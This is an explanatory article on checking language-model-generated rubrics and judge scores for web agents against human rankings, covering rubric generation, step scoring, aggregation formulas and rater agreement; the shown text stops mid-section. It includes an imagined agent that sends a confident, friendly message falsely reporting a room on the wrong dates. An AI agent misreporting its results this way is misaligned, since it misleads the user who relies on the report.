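# Validating LLM-Generated Evaluation Rubrics Against Human Rankings

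## What a generated rubric is and why it is compared with human rankings

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking a piece of work, often with a weight for each criterion and a description of what earns each score. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays. Researchers now use them to mark the output of language models, and increasingly they use generated rubrics, which a language model writes, usually from the task description alone. A model called the judge then scores the work against the rubric. Because both steps can run without human involvement, researchers check the scores by asking people to rank some of the same work and measuring how closely their ranking matches the order given by the scores.

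### Two attempts at one hotel booking

Web agents are language models that operate a browser by clicking and typing. One test task is to reserve a room at the Legoland Hotel in Carlsbad, California, through the travel site Orbitz, from 30 October to 2 November, and to tell the user if the hotel has no rooms. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists every action of one attempt. The agent started on the Bing homepage and went straight to Orbitz, reasoning that the task named that site. It typed the hotel's name, clicked the calendar forward to October, chose both dates and ran the search. It then filtered the results by the hotel's name and found "We are sold out" on the hotel's listing. At the sixteenth step, it reported this to the user and stopped.

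A second agent with the same task might open Orbitz and type the hotel's name, but leave the calendar at the dates the site fills in. It then sends a friendly, well-written message saying that the hotel has a room and giving the nightly rate shown. Anyone who wanted the room would rank the first attempt above the second. Neither agent booked anything, but the second gave its user false information about the dates they need, while the first agent's user knows to look for another hotel.

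The second agent's closing message gives no sign of the mistake, so a person needs the trajectory, the full record of the attempt, to see it. *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) defines a trajectory as a series of steps, each with a thought, an action and an observation. In the Orbitz attempt, the decision to skip Bing is a thought, a click on the calendar is an action, and the resulting page, with its sold-out notice, is an observation.

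Ding's system writes a rubric for each type of task. Its prompt contains the task description and an instruction to produce a set number of criteria, five by default, that bear directly on success and do not overlap, each with a weight and five described score levels. For a hotel booking the system produced these:

| Criterion | Weight | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Search precision | 0.25 | Correct filters for date, location and price |
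| Form completion | 0.25 | Every required field filled |
| Error recovery | 0.20 | Recovery from errors and from CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep bots out) |
| Confirmation verification | 0.20 | A record of the booking confirmation |
| Minimal action | 0.10 | No redundant steps |

The imagined second agent would lose marks under this rubric for searching for the wrong dates. The rubric fits the real attempt less well, because an agent can't fill in the guest form or record a confirmation for a room that is sold out. A judge that took the criteria literally could withhold marks on criteria worth 45% of the total weight, even though the agent did everything its user wanted. Ding's system wrote the rubric for a different hotel task, and a model that had seen the Legoland task, with its clause about full hotels, might have written a better one. The judge that Awadallah and colleagues used gave the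 attempt full marks.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a worse mismatch from a real case in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. An agent had to find the cheapest well-rated hotel in Jakarta on Booking.com for three nights in December, then find the nearest coffee shop and report its name and address. The attempt earned 2 points out of 8 under one generated rubric, a failure, and Rosset and colleagues attribute four of the six lost points to requirements the user never made. The same attempt earned 9 out of 9 under a rubric from their improved generator.

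Both rubrics look reasonable, but people who examine the attempt consider it a success, which supports the second. A human ranking provides many such judgments. To produce this reference ranking, annotators either order the attempts directly or rate them one by one, in which case researchers convert the ratings into an order. A rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1, then measures how closely the judge's order matches the reference ranking. Comparing order is convenient because people and models use scales differently. If a judge scores every attempt one point higher than a person does, their rankings are still the same.

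### Why models write the criteria

The first judges used a single set of criteria for all tasks, which is simpler. Ding objects that the usual criteria, such as helpfulness, fluency and safety, come from the evaluation of chat assistants. An agent that chains calls to several online services succeeds by picking the right service, passing it the right parameters and recovering from errors, and a helpfulness rubric covers none of this. A fluency criterion can even lower the score of an agent whose output is correct but compact and meant for another machine. In the hotel example, it would favour the second agent's pleasant message.

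Ding tested the point on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. The judge's scores correlated with expert rankings at 0.51 with generic fixed criteria, 0.65 with a fixed template for web tasks, and 0.72 with criteria generated for each task, before a further refinement of the scoring. Most of the improvement therefore came from using criteria suited to web tasks, and a smaller part from having a model write them for each task. In a separate study, five experts rated rubrics for 60 tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. For how well they covered what success requires, the generic criteria scored 1.6, the generated ones 4.1, and rubrics written by human experts 4.5.

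Human experts write somewhat better rubrics, but they are expensive. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), cites HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. Few projects can pay for that, and a developer who collects agent attempts across thousands of websites constantly needs new criteria.

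Chen and colleagues trace the rubric to educational measurement and its arrival in language-model research to about 2023. That year, MT-Bench used a model to give overall verdicts on chat answers, and G-Eval had a model mark every summary against the same few written criteria. In 2024, researchers began to derive criteria from user feedback. In a technique called SPUR, a language model read Bing Copilot conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and wrote down what seemed to please or annoy them. *RUBICON* (Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to an assistant that helps programmers debug code. GPT-4 drafted a large pool of criteria from labelled conversations, and a selection step kept those that best separated the good conversations from the bad. Rubrics for individual tasks spread in 2025 and 2026, as developers also started to use rubric scores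 as rewards in training.

This last change removed people's verdicts from the process of writing the criteria. SPUR and RUBICON started from those verdicts, so their criteria included some human judgement. A model that writes a rubric from a task description relies only on its general training to determine what makes, for example, a good hotel booking. People are involved only afterwards, if at all, to check the scores.

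### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated runs or different raters give the same scores. Validity is the degree to which the scores measure what they are meant to, which here is the quality people see in the work. Reliability is much easier to test because it only requires running the judge again.

A judge's consistency across runs is also easy to mistake for validity. In an example from *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of web-agent attempts for testing judges, a user told an agent to buy cereal. The agent put the cereal in the shopping cart and stopped, and the judge passed the attempt. A judge that treats adding an item to the cart as buying it will pass that attempt on every run, so its verdicts will be perfectly consistent but wrong.

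Ding recommends using a judge once its results over repeated runs agree with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The best version of the system scored 0.85 on WebArena. But a judge that consistently made the cereal mistake could also reach 0.80. Ding's evidence for validity is instead the 0.79 correlation with expert rankings, which required three expert annotators to obtain.

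In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether making LLM judges agree more with one another also makes them agree more with people. They had five judges from three companies mark news summaries, medical conversations and chat dialogues, found the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, and had a model rewrite those criteria more clearly. On the summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Agreement with human experts changed by -0.007, with an interval that includes zero (-0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

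The clearer wording led the judges to interpret the criteria more alike, but not as the experts did. Han and Kim cite earlier research that suggests a possible reason, which is that models may settle on a shared standard to which human annotators give little weight. The experiment tested only one way of rewriting rubrics, and the result was clear only for the summaries. It still shows that agreement among judges can't replace asking people.

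Poor reliability still matters, because noise in the scores limits how well they can match anything else. When Rosset and colleagues ran their system repeatedly with identical prompts, its agreement with human labels on whether the task had succeeded ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. They attributed the variation to the model writing a somewhat different rubric each time. A reliability test for generated rubrics therefore has to repeat both the rubric generation and the scoring.

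Some recent benchmarks compare their judge's scores with human ones. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents that have to respect a user's preferences, people checked 100 trajectories and agreed with the judge on 95.7% of the individual criteria. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another phone-agent benchmark, the rank correlation between human and judge scores over 128 trajectories was 0.86. Agreement was high, but people marked the attempts against the benchmark's own rubric in both cases, so it shows only that the judge applies the criteria much as a person would. People without the rubric might have ranked the attempts in a different order, as happened with the Jakarta rubric.

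### What depends on the comparison

An agent's published success rate can depend heavily on the judge. WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, has its own judge, which uses screenshots and the agent's final answer but no rubric. Under that judge, Microsoft's small agent Fara-7B succeeded on 74.6% of the tasks. When Rosset and colleagues marked the same attempts with their rubric-based judge, the Universal Verifier, the rate was 37.9%. For an agent running on the larger model GPT-5, the rates were 90.6% and 71.0%. The GPT-5 agent leads under both judges, but its lead is 16 points with WebVoyager's judge and 33 with the Universal Verifier, and someone deciding whether Fara-7B is good enough would get opposite impressions.

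Human labels help to decide which judge to believe. In-house annotators labelled 140 attempts from another benchmark, following the team's own guidelines. WebVoyager's judge passed 45% of the attempts that the annotators had failed, while the Universal Verifier passed 1%. But the Universal Verifier failed 32% of the attempts that the annotators had passed, compared with 24% for WebVoyager's judge. The 74.6% from WebVoyager's judge is therefore probably much too high, and the Universal Verifier's 37.9% may be somewhat low.

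The scores can also be used to train agents. Ding used them to pair better attempts with worse ones, then trained a small model to prefer the better attempt in each pair. This raised the share of WebArena tasks the agent completed from 12.3% to 27.8%. Training on pairs from Prometheus, an earlier judge model whose scores matched the experts' less closely, raised it to only 21.0%.

Errors in the scores enter training the same way. Awadallah and colleagues collect attempts on live websites as examples for new agents to imitate. They admit an attempt only if its process score, a graded mark for how well the agent worked, is at least 0.8 out of 1. It must also pass checks on efficiency and on whether the agent asked the user before irreversible steps. A separate outcome label, yes or no, records whether the agent reached the goal. In one test attempt, the agent had to find five openings for a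 chemistry research scientist in Madison, Wisconsin. It searched sensibly and returned five listings, but one was in Verona, a different town. The process score was 0.94 and the outcome label was failure. A live-web attempt with that process score would meet the 0.8 threshold, and an agent trained on it would imitate a search that ignored the user's choice of city.

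## How a rubric turns a task record into a score

To score an agent on the five hotel-booking criteria, a judge has to apply them to a record of many steps, and the system's designer has to decide how to combine the results. These decisions can change which attempt ranks first, even with the same criteria and judge. Ding published a formula for each stage, so small examples can show their effects.

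### Writing the rubric before seeing the attempt

Ding's prompt tells the model to act as an expert evaluator and describe concrete, task-specific behaviour for every score level, where 1 means broken work, 3 acceptable and 5 exemplary. The model also weights the criteria to suit the task. For retrieving supply-chain data from online services, it gave 0.30 to choosing the right service, 0.30 to passing the right parameters and only 0.05 to formatting the output.

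A program then checks the rubric. The names of the criteria must differ enough in meaning, the weights must add up to 1 (give or take 1%), and every criterion must have all five levels. If the rubric fails, the model tries once more, and if that also fails, the system uses a ready-made template for the domain. These checks cover only the rubric's form, so the hotel rubric would probably pass even though it fits poorly when the hotel is full.

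The system saves each rubric and reuses it for tasks of the same type. Ding reports that this cuts the cost of model calls by more than 95% with no loss of quality. But a reused rubric can't account for new details in a task, such as the Legoland user's instruction about sold-out rooms.

The judge sees an attempt only after the rubric is finished. This order matters for a ranking because every attempt at a task must be scored on the same criteria. A judge that wrote its criteria after reading an attempt might pick whatever that attempt did well. For the friendly message about an available room, it might include criteria for clarity and price but none for the dates. The next attempt would then be scored on different criteria, and the two scores would not be comparable.

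In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found signs of a related bias in judges that apply several criteria at once. In one of their datasets, InfoBench, people answered yes-or-no questions about whether a response followed each part of an instruction. When GPT-4o answered all the questions about a response in a single call, it leaned heavily towards yes, and its rank correlation with the human answers was 0.167. With a separate call for each question, the correlation was 0.464. On student essays the gap was much smaller, and for some criteria the single call had the higher correlation. Huynh and colleagues tested only fixed criteria, but a first impression could influence a judge even more if the judge also wrote the criteria.

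Writing the rubric first forces the model to guess what might happen. The model can write a conditional criterion for a possibility that the task description mentions, such as "if the hotel has no rooms, the agent tells the user." Events that the description leaves out, such as a website going down halfway through, are harder to anticipate.

### A score for every step

For each step and each criterion, the judge receives the step's thought, action and observation, along with the criterion's name and five levels. It returns a score from 1 to 5 and a number from 0 to 1 that Ding calls confidence. This number mostly reflects how relevant the step is to the criterion. For example, a click on the calendar is very relevant to search precision but irrelevant to the booking confirmation. The judge also gives a reason, which the system keeps for debugging but doesn't use in the calculation.

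The Orbitz attempt took 16 steps, so marking each step on five criteria would require 80 calls to the judge. Ding puts a typical WebArena attempt at about eight steps, or 40 calls. A judge that gives one overall verdict needs only one call, but marking each step lets a developer trace a low score to a particular step.

A judge that sees one step at a time has little information about the rest of the attempt. Ding's description of the call also doesn't list the user's request as an input. If a reused rubric mentions only "the correct dates", the judge may have to take those dates from the agent's own thoughts, where they may be wrong.

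### Three ways to combine the steps

The system next reduces the step scores for each criterion to a single number, by default a weighted mean that favours later steps. In an attempt with K steps, step k has a weight of e^(λk/(K − 1)), where λ sets how strongly the mean favours later steps. At the default λ of 0.5, the last step counts about 1.65 times as much as the first. Ding tried values from 0, which weights all steps equally, to 2, which makes the last step count more than seven times as much as the first. The scores agreed best with the experts at 0.5.

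Ding offers two alternatives. The geometric mean multiplies the K scores together and takes the K-th root, and the minimum is simply the lowest step score. Here is how the three methods treat some invented four-step attempts, if the judge has full confidence at every step:

| Step scores | Recency-weighted mean (λ = 0.5) | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4 |
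| 1, 5, 5, 5 | 4.23 | 3.34 | 1 |
| 5, 5, 5, 1 | 3.74 | 3.34 | 1 |

The recency-weighted mean rewards good work overall and a strong finish, so the attempt that recovers from a bad start ranks first. The geometric mean rewards evenness, and the minimum rewards only the absence of bad steps, so both rank the steady attempt first. Neither depends on when the bad step happened.

The best method depends on how much harm a bad step does. An agent that clicks the wrong date and then corrects it does its user no harm, but the minimum could still give it the lowest possible score. Ding recommends the minimum for safety-critical tasks, where any failed step should disqualify the attempt.

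The formulas for the geometric mean and the minimum also leave out confidence. Suppose the judge scores a click on a calendar 1 for confirmation verification because the page shows no confirmation, and sets its confidence to 0 because the click has nothing to do with confirmations. The minimum for that criterion is then 1, whatever the agent does later.

### A mistake in the published mean

The recency-weighted mean does use confidence, but the formula in Ding's main text appears to contain an error:

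criterion score = sum of (score × confidence × step weight) ÷ sum of (step weight)

If four equally weighted steps all earn a 5, with confidences of 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, the numerator is 5 × 2.4 = 12 and the denominator is 4. The criterion score is therefore 3.0, or "acceptable", even though every step was exemplary.

In an appendix, Ding divides by total confidence instead. The same example then gives the correct score of 12 ÷ 2.4 = 5. When step weights are unequal, the corresponding divisor is the sum of confidence × step weight.

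The error grows with the number of irrelevant steps. A 16-step attempt might have four steps that deal with the search and twelve others with a confidence of 0.1 for search precision. If every step scores 5 and the step weights are equal, the main-text formula gives about 1.6 for a flawless search. The error can also change the ranking. If two agents search equally well, the one that needs more steps to fill in the guest form gets a lower search score.

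The appendix also contains a proof that weighting by confidence gives the least noisy unbiased estimate, assuming that scores with low confidence are proportionally noisier. An unbiased average needs weights that add up to 1. The weights in the appendix version do, but the weights in the main text do so only if the judge is fully confident about every step, so the appendix version is the better choice for rebuilding the system.

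That version can't produce a score when no step relates to a criterion, because total confidence is then zero. This could happen with form completion in the Orbitz attempt, where the agent never reached a form. The designer then has to either give the criterion a low score or drop it.

### Adding up the criteria

The system multiplies each criterion's score by its weight and adds the results to get the final score. The table below applies the published hotel weights to three attempts at the Legoland task: the real one, the imagined one that reports a room on the wrong dates, and another imagined one that books a room on those dates. The scores are also invented. They assume a judge that takes the rubric literally and gives a 1 for a missing form or confirmation.

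| Criterion | Weight | Reports that the hotel is full | Reports a room on the wrong dates | Books the wrong dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search precision | 0.25 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Form completion | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Error recovery | 0.20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Confirmation verification | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Minimal action | 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **3.20** | **2.45** | **4.25** |

The rubric correctly ranks the two agents that only report back, because both lose the same marks for the missing form and confirmation. But the agent that booked a room its user can't use scores higher than both. In a weighted sum, good marks on some criteria can offset a disastrous mark on another. For the same reason, averaging can give too much credit to an attempt that never reaches its goal.

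Ding's remedy is a filter that rejects any attempt scoring below a set level, 2.5 by default, on any criterion. It would reject the wrong booking for its low search score. But it would also reject the attempt in which the agent correctly reported a full hotel, because the criteria give that attempt low scores for the form and the confirmation.

Ding also offers a proof that no threshold on the total score could replace the filter. The proof assumes that the other criteria can score as high as necessary, but the scale stops at 5. With the hotel weights, a total of at least 4.75 is possible only if every criterion scores at least 2.5. A threshold that strict would reject an attempt that scored 4 on everything, so the filter is still more practical.

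### Yes-or-no criteria and mixed rubrics

Many rubrics have no levels. Each criterion is a requirement that the work either meets or fails, and the score is the share of requirements met. InfoBench works this way, and *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real user chats in Brazilian Portuguese, uses the same formula on a scale from 0 to 100. Chen and colleagues point out that a list of separate verdicts shows where the work fell short, which a single overall score can't do. With yes-or-no questions, the judge also doesn't have to tell a 3 from a 4. However, a near miss counts the same as a complete failure unless the rubric includes separate criteria for intermediate stages.

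A rubric can also combine formats. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software that accepts three kinds of criteria: yes-or-no questions, ordered levels, and unordered categories, such as the type of error a response contains. Each answer has a value between 0 and 1. The software calls the judge once per criterion and gives it the whole piece of work each time, so the 16-step hotel attempt would need five calls instead of 80. When a criterion has several options, the software shuffles them, because many judges favour certain positions in a list.

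Weights in Autorubric can be negative, which lets a rubric penalise specific mistakes that its writer has thought of in advance. The software multiplies each criterion's value by its weight, adds up the results, divides by the total of the positive weights and limits the score to between 0 and 1. If the hotel criteria were yes-or-no questions, the agent that booked the wrong dates would earn 0.75 and the one that reported a full hotel 0.55. Adding the criterion "books dates the user did not ask for", with a weight of -1, would lower the wrong booking's score to 0.

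Autorubric also lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. By default, it then drops the criterion and its weight from the score. If the judge gave this answer for the form and the confirmation, the agent that reported a full hotel would score 0.55 out of 0.55, or 1. But under the default instructions, the judge should use this answer rarely, for cases such as a missing attachment or garbled text, and never just because the work doesn't meet the criterion. A judge that applies the criteria literally would probably still fail the agent on both, so a conditional criterion is safer.

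Rao and Callison-Burch tested mixed rubrics on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On the only yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, the judge matched the reference label in 87% of cases. On four criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness, it matched exactly in 38% to 58% of cases and came within one level in 85% to 93%. The higher exact-match rate doesn't prove that yes-or-no criteria are more reliable, because a judge with only two options is more often right by chance, and factual accuracy may be easier to judge than helpfulness. For ranking, being one level off may not matter much if the judge errs in the same direction each time.

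### How finely to divide a rubric

Ding varied the number of criteria and found the best agreement with experts at five. Using a single criterion lowered the correlation from 0.79 to 0.61, and using more than six brought no further benefit. Ding reasons that too few criteria leave out parts of the task, while too many overlap and confuse the judge.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They gave judges a complete expert rubric in one call and compared the results with two ways of splitting it up. For essays and for responses to harmful requests, a model turned the rubric into a tree of weighted criteria and subcriteria. For biology questions and for the logs of agents that order DNA, the judge instead ticked off a list of items one at a time. The table gives the average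 distance from the expert scores, as a fraction of the scale, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| Material | Whole rubric | Split rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.134 | 0.136 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| Logs of DNA-ordering agents | 0.038 | 0.086 |

The whole rubric also produced a smaller error than the item list with the other four judges, except on the biology answers. There, the item list reduced the error for the three weaker models, most of all for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 0.263 to 0.155. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble handling many requirements at once. There are only 48 biology answers, so most of the differences on them are within the margin of error.

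The two studies made different comparisons. RAND's whole rubric for essays already describes argument, organisation, vocabulary and grammar at each of six score levels, so splitting it gives the judge little new information. Ding's version with one criterion is close to asking for an overall verdict, so each additional criterion gives the judge new information about what to look for. Together, the results suggest that a judge benefits from detailed criteria but doesn't necessarily need to score them separately.

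RAND also measured scoring error rather than ranking. A split rubric that scored every attempt one point too low would have a large error but still rank the attempts perfectly. The large gap on harmful requests therefore does not necessarily mean that the split rubric ranks the responses badly. The judges were also older models, and Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models because of their cost and less reproducible answers.

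Five is probably not the right number everywhere. On synthetic essays, Dev and colleagues tried two to four criteria with two to four subcriteria each. GPT-4.1 mini did best with three criteria of two subcriteria each, while Claude 3.5 Haiku did best with either two criteria of two subcriteria each or four criteria of four, depending on which model had split the rubric.

Research on people's own overall and separate marks is equally mixed. When Huynh and colleagues had GPT-4o rate InfoBench responses as a whole, its correlation with people's overall ratings was 0.536, higher than the 0.464 for separate questions. With essays, splitting the score usually helped GPT-4o when the overall rubric was complicated and usually hurt when it was simpler. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that judges that gave one overall score agreed better with people when they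 had detailed guidelines, while judges that scored separate criteria usually did better with a few keywords. Five fully described levels for each criterion, as in Ding's rubrics, may therefore be more detail than some judges can use.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested 103 criteria on students' answers in economics and medical education, and calculated the total from the criterion scores instead of asking a model for it. Replacing one human rater with the best model lowered agreement among the raters on 12 criteria and did not lower it on the other 91. The best configuration also varied, so a developer has to check the scores against human ratings for each task and criterion.

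## Where the human rankings come from and how far they can be trusted

Researchers collect reference rankings mainly by asking people to rate each attempt on a scale, choose the better of two attempts, or mark each attempt as a pass or a failure. Each method loses some information, and the choice of method can change which attempt ranks first.

### Ratings, choices and pass-or-fail labels

Ratings are the quickest way to rank many attempts. A rater needs 20 ratings to cover 20 attempts, but 190 side-by-side choices to compare every pair. But people use rating scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected expert judgements of aesthetic quality both ways. On the rating scale, one rater's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% among raters.

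Side-by-side choices avoid this problem because they need no scale. In the same study, each rater's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when the raters made choices, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings. But a choice doesn't record how much better the winner was. Raters also differ in how readily they call a tie. Some never did, while one did for 25.7% of pairs.

The two methods can also produce different rankings. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people rated responses from 1 to 7, either one at a time or in pairs. The rankings derived from the two sets of ratings were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers' explanation is that people pay attention to different qualities when they can see a second response.

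Pass-or-fail labels are close to what a user wants to know, but they don't rank the attempts within each group. An agent that books a hotel for the wrong dates and one that never finds the hotel both fail, although the first does more harm. Labels also exaggerate small differences near the boundary. Rosset and colleagues had raters give process scores from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as a pass. Two raters who gave 0.75 and 0.85 would disagree on the label, while two who gave 0.1 and 0.7 would agree. The raters' raw scores correlated at 0.62, but their kappa on the resulting labels was 0.36.

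### Who the raters are and how many see each attempt

For each of the three benchmarks, Ding had three annotators label 300 pairs of trajectories. They followed written instructions that included a rubric with a 1 to 5 scale and rules for resolving disagreements. Their kappa was above 0.82, which is high, but shared instructions make people's judgements more alike, so people who had only the task description might have agreed less.

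Raters who work closely with a judge's developers can also make the judge look better. Rosset and colleagues' in-house annotators followed guidelines based on the same principles as the Universal Verifier, and the team repeatedly adjusted the verifier to agree better with the annotators' labels. The resulting kappa of 0.64 is therefore probably higher than it would be with outside raters.

Even a large group of experts can share a narrow perspective. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) had three experts mark each of 1,994 answers, but warns that the judgements may reflect the culture and language of its North American raters.

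The number of raters needed depends on how much they agree. If any two raters' scores correlate at r, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When raters' scores correlate at 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of two raters a reliability of 0.67, three raters 0.75 and nine raters 0.90. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people marked 300 responses with an average correlation of 0.967. The formula gives their average a reliability of 0.996, which matches the reported value. A single rater would have been almost as reliable there, but not on tasks where people often disagree.

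It also matters which trajectories each rater sees. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that look up financial data and had six raters score 90 trajectories from three models. A different pair scored each model. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score on all three criteria, followed by Qwen3.5-397B and then DeepSeek-V3.2. Cao and colleagues write that this order also holds for each rater, but no rater scored more than one model. On the quality of the final answer, one of GPT-5.4's raters gave an average score of 2.40, while one of Qwen's raters gave 2.90. The human ranking of the models could therefore partly reflect which pair was stricter. Having every rater score some trajectories from every model would have avoided this.

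### Merging the answers

When several people judge the same attempts, the order in which researchers combine and compare their judgments can affect the result. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) gives an example in which three people rate item A at 3, 2 and 3, and item B at 3, 3 and 4. Merging the ratings first gives both items a 3, so they tie. Comparing each person's ratings first gives one tie and two votes for B, so B wins.

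Majority votes on side-by-side choices can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose one rater ranks three attempts A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every attempt loses to another, so someone has to choose a rule for breaking the cycle.

A simple majority also gives every rater the same influence. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) compares this with methods that estimate each rater's reliability and weight the votes accordingly. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) instead checks whether the raters agree enough for their choices to be combined. Four people with data science experience made side-by-side choices, which the researchers combined into one ranking. The researchers then calculated Kendall's W, which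 is 1 if all raters give the same order and close to 0 if their orders have little in common.

Weighting by reliability assumes that disagreement comes from mistakes, but it doesn't always. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive, where annotators had also highlighted the words behind their decision. Of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 73.1% had highlighted substantially overlapping words. They had apparently noticed the same evidence but applied different thresholds for calling a post hateful. Raters of web agents could disagree for the same reason, for example over whether a search for five jobs in Madison fails if one listing is in Verona, and a majority vote would record only the more popular answer.

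### Agreement between people as a yardstick

Because people disagree, researchers often compare a judge's agreement with people to the agreement among people. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites human agreement of 81% on MT-Bench and 66% on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on chatbot answers. A judge that agreed with people 75% of the time would fall below the human figure on MT-Bench but above it on Chatbot Arena.

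The fairest comparison treats the judge as one more rater. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to find harmful social behaviour, such as flattery, in chatbot responses. Two people labelled each of 90 responses, and the researchers compared the judge with each person separately. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the raters, and 0.76 between the raters themselves. In a second study, of 180 responses, the figures were 0.65 and 0.73. In both studies, the judge agreed with the raters almost as much as they agreed with each other.

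The gaps are larger on some criteria than in the overall figures. In the second study, people agreed with one another on 90% of the flattery labels, while the judge agreed with them on only 70%. Each criterion had just 20 responses, so the exact gap is uncertain, but two judges from other companies did worse on flattery.

A judge can also agree with an expert about as well as a second expert does, yet make different mistakes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. An expert labelled 320 responses, and a second expert labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. On a four-way label for what happened to the chatbot's original claim, the judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.52, compared with 0.54 between the experts. Yet where both experts gave the same label, the judge matched it only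 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the researchers reduced the four labels to two, whether the chatbot kept or dropped the claim. Disagreement between the experts therefore can't explain all of the judge's errors, since many occurred where the experts agreed.

### Why matching an average is easier

Cao and colleagues' judge seemed to agree with people about the quality of the final answer better than people agreed with one another. The two raters of each trajectory had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.567, while the judge's agreement with the average of their scores was 0.720 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. These are different measures, so the size of the gap is only approximate. On the other two criteria, the raters agreed with each other better than the judge agreed with them, with 0.709 against 0.631 for the relevance of the agent's actions and 0.979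 against 0.857 for their logical order.

The main reason for the 0.720 is that the judge was compared with the average of two raters' scores, which is easier to match than one rater's scores. One of GPT-5.4's raters gave its answers an average of 3.20 and the other 2.40. These averages differ by 0.8, but a judge that averaged 2.80 would match their midpoint exactly. Cao and colleagues also say that averaging removes the differences in strictness between raters.

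Random errors have a similar effect. Suppose each rater's score is the true quality of the attempt plus a personal error, and that quality and error vary by the same amount. Two raters' scores then correlate at 0.50. One rater's scores correlate at 0.58 with the average of two other people, and at 0.71 with the average of a very large group, because errors partly cancel out in an average. A judge exactly as error-prone as each rater would therefore seem better than all of them if it were compared with the average of more people than they were.

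Majority votes help in the same way. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models generally agree better with the majority label of three people than with each person's own label. It adds that this need not make the models more accurate, since a majority can overrule an equally defensible minority view.

A fair test would remove one person from the group and check whether the judge or that person agrees more often with the rest. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) did this for judgements of which argument is more persuasive. People agreed with one another on only 56.0% of pairs, while the judge agreed with the majority on 72.0%. In 84.1% of the leave-one-out comparisons, the judge agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the excluded person did. This result is better evidence for the judge than the gap between 56.0% and 72.0%, but it shows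 only that the judge is good at predicting people's opinions on a question where opinions vary widely.

### How far one person is from the group

An average may not represent any particular rater well. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures this with MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of chatbot responses. Each person says which response is more helpful, more truthful and less harmful, and picks an overall winner.

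Pan and colleagues used no language model for this test. They applied a fixed rule to the criterion scores: a response wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response is better on a different criterion, the rule gives no winner. They then checked how often the rule's winner differed from a rater's own overall choice:

| Source of the criterion scores | Disagreements in 2,707 comparisons | Rate |
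|---|---|---|
| The rater's own scores | 16 | 0.6% |
| The average of the other three raters' scores | 780 | 28.8% |

Using one other rater's scores instead of the average produced a similar result. On the 2,175 comparisons that allowed this test, disagreement was 29.4 percentage points higher than with the rater's own scores. The increase therefore comes from people differing about which response is more helpful or truthful, not from averaging. The rule's choice of winner reflects those differences.

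The 0.6% may be unusually low because people who have already decided on a winner could mark the criteria to fit. Even so, the audit shows that a judge could use criteria everyone accepts, reproduce the average person's scores perfectly and still contradict a particular user in more than a quarter of these comparisons. Such disagreements might be less common for web agents, since people are more likely to agree on whether an agent chose the right dates than on whether an answer is helpful.

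### When raters see the judge's verdict

All of these comparisons assume that people reach their judgements independently of the judge. Rosset and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. For CUAVerifierBench, their collection of human-labelled attempts, at least two outside raters from the company Browserbase labelled each of 106 attempts by Fara-7B. The raters first practised on ten attempts with known answers.

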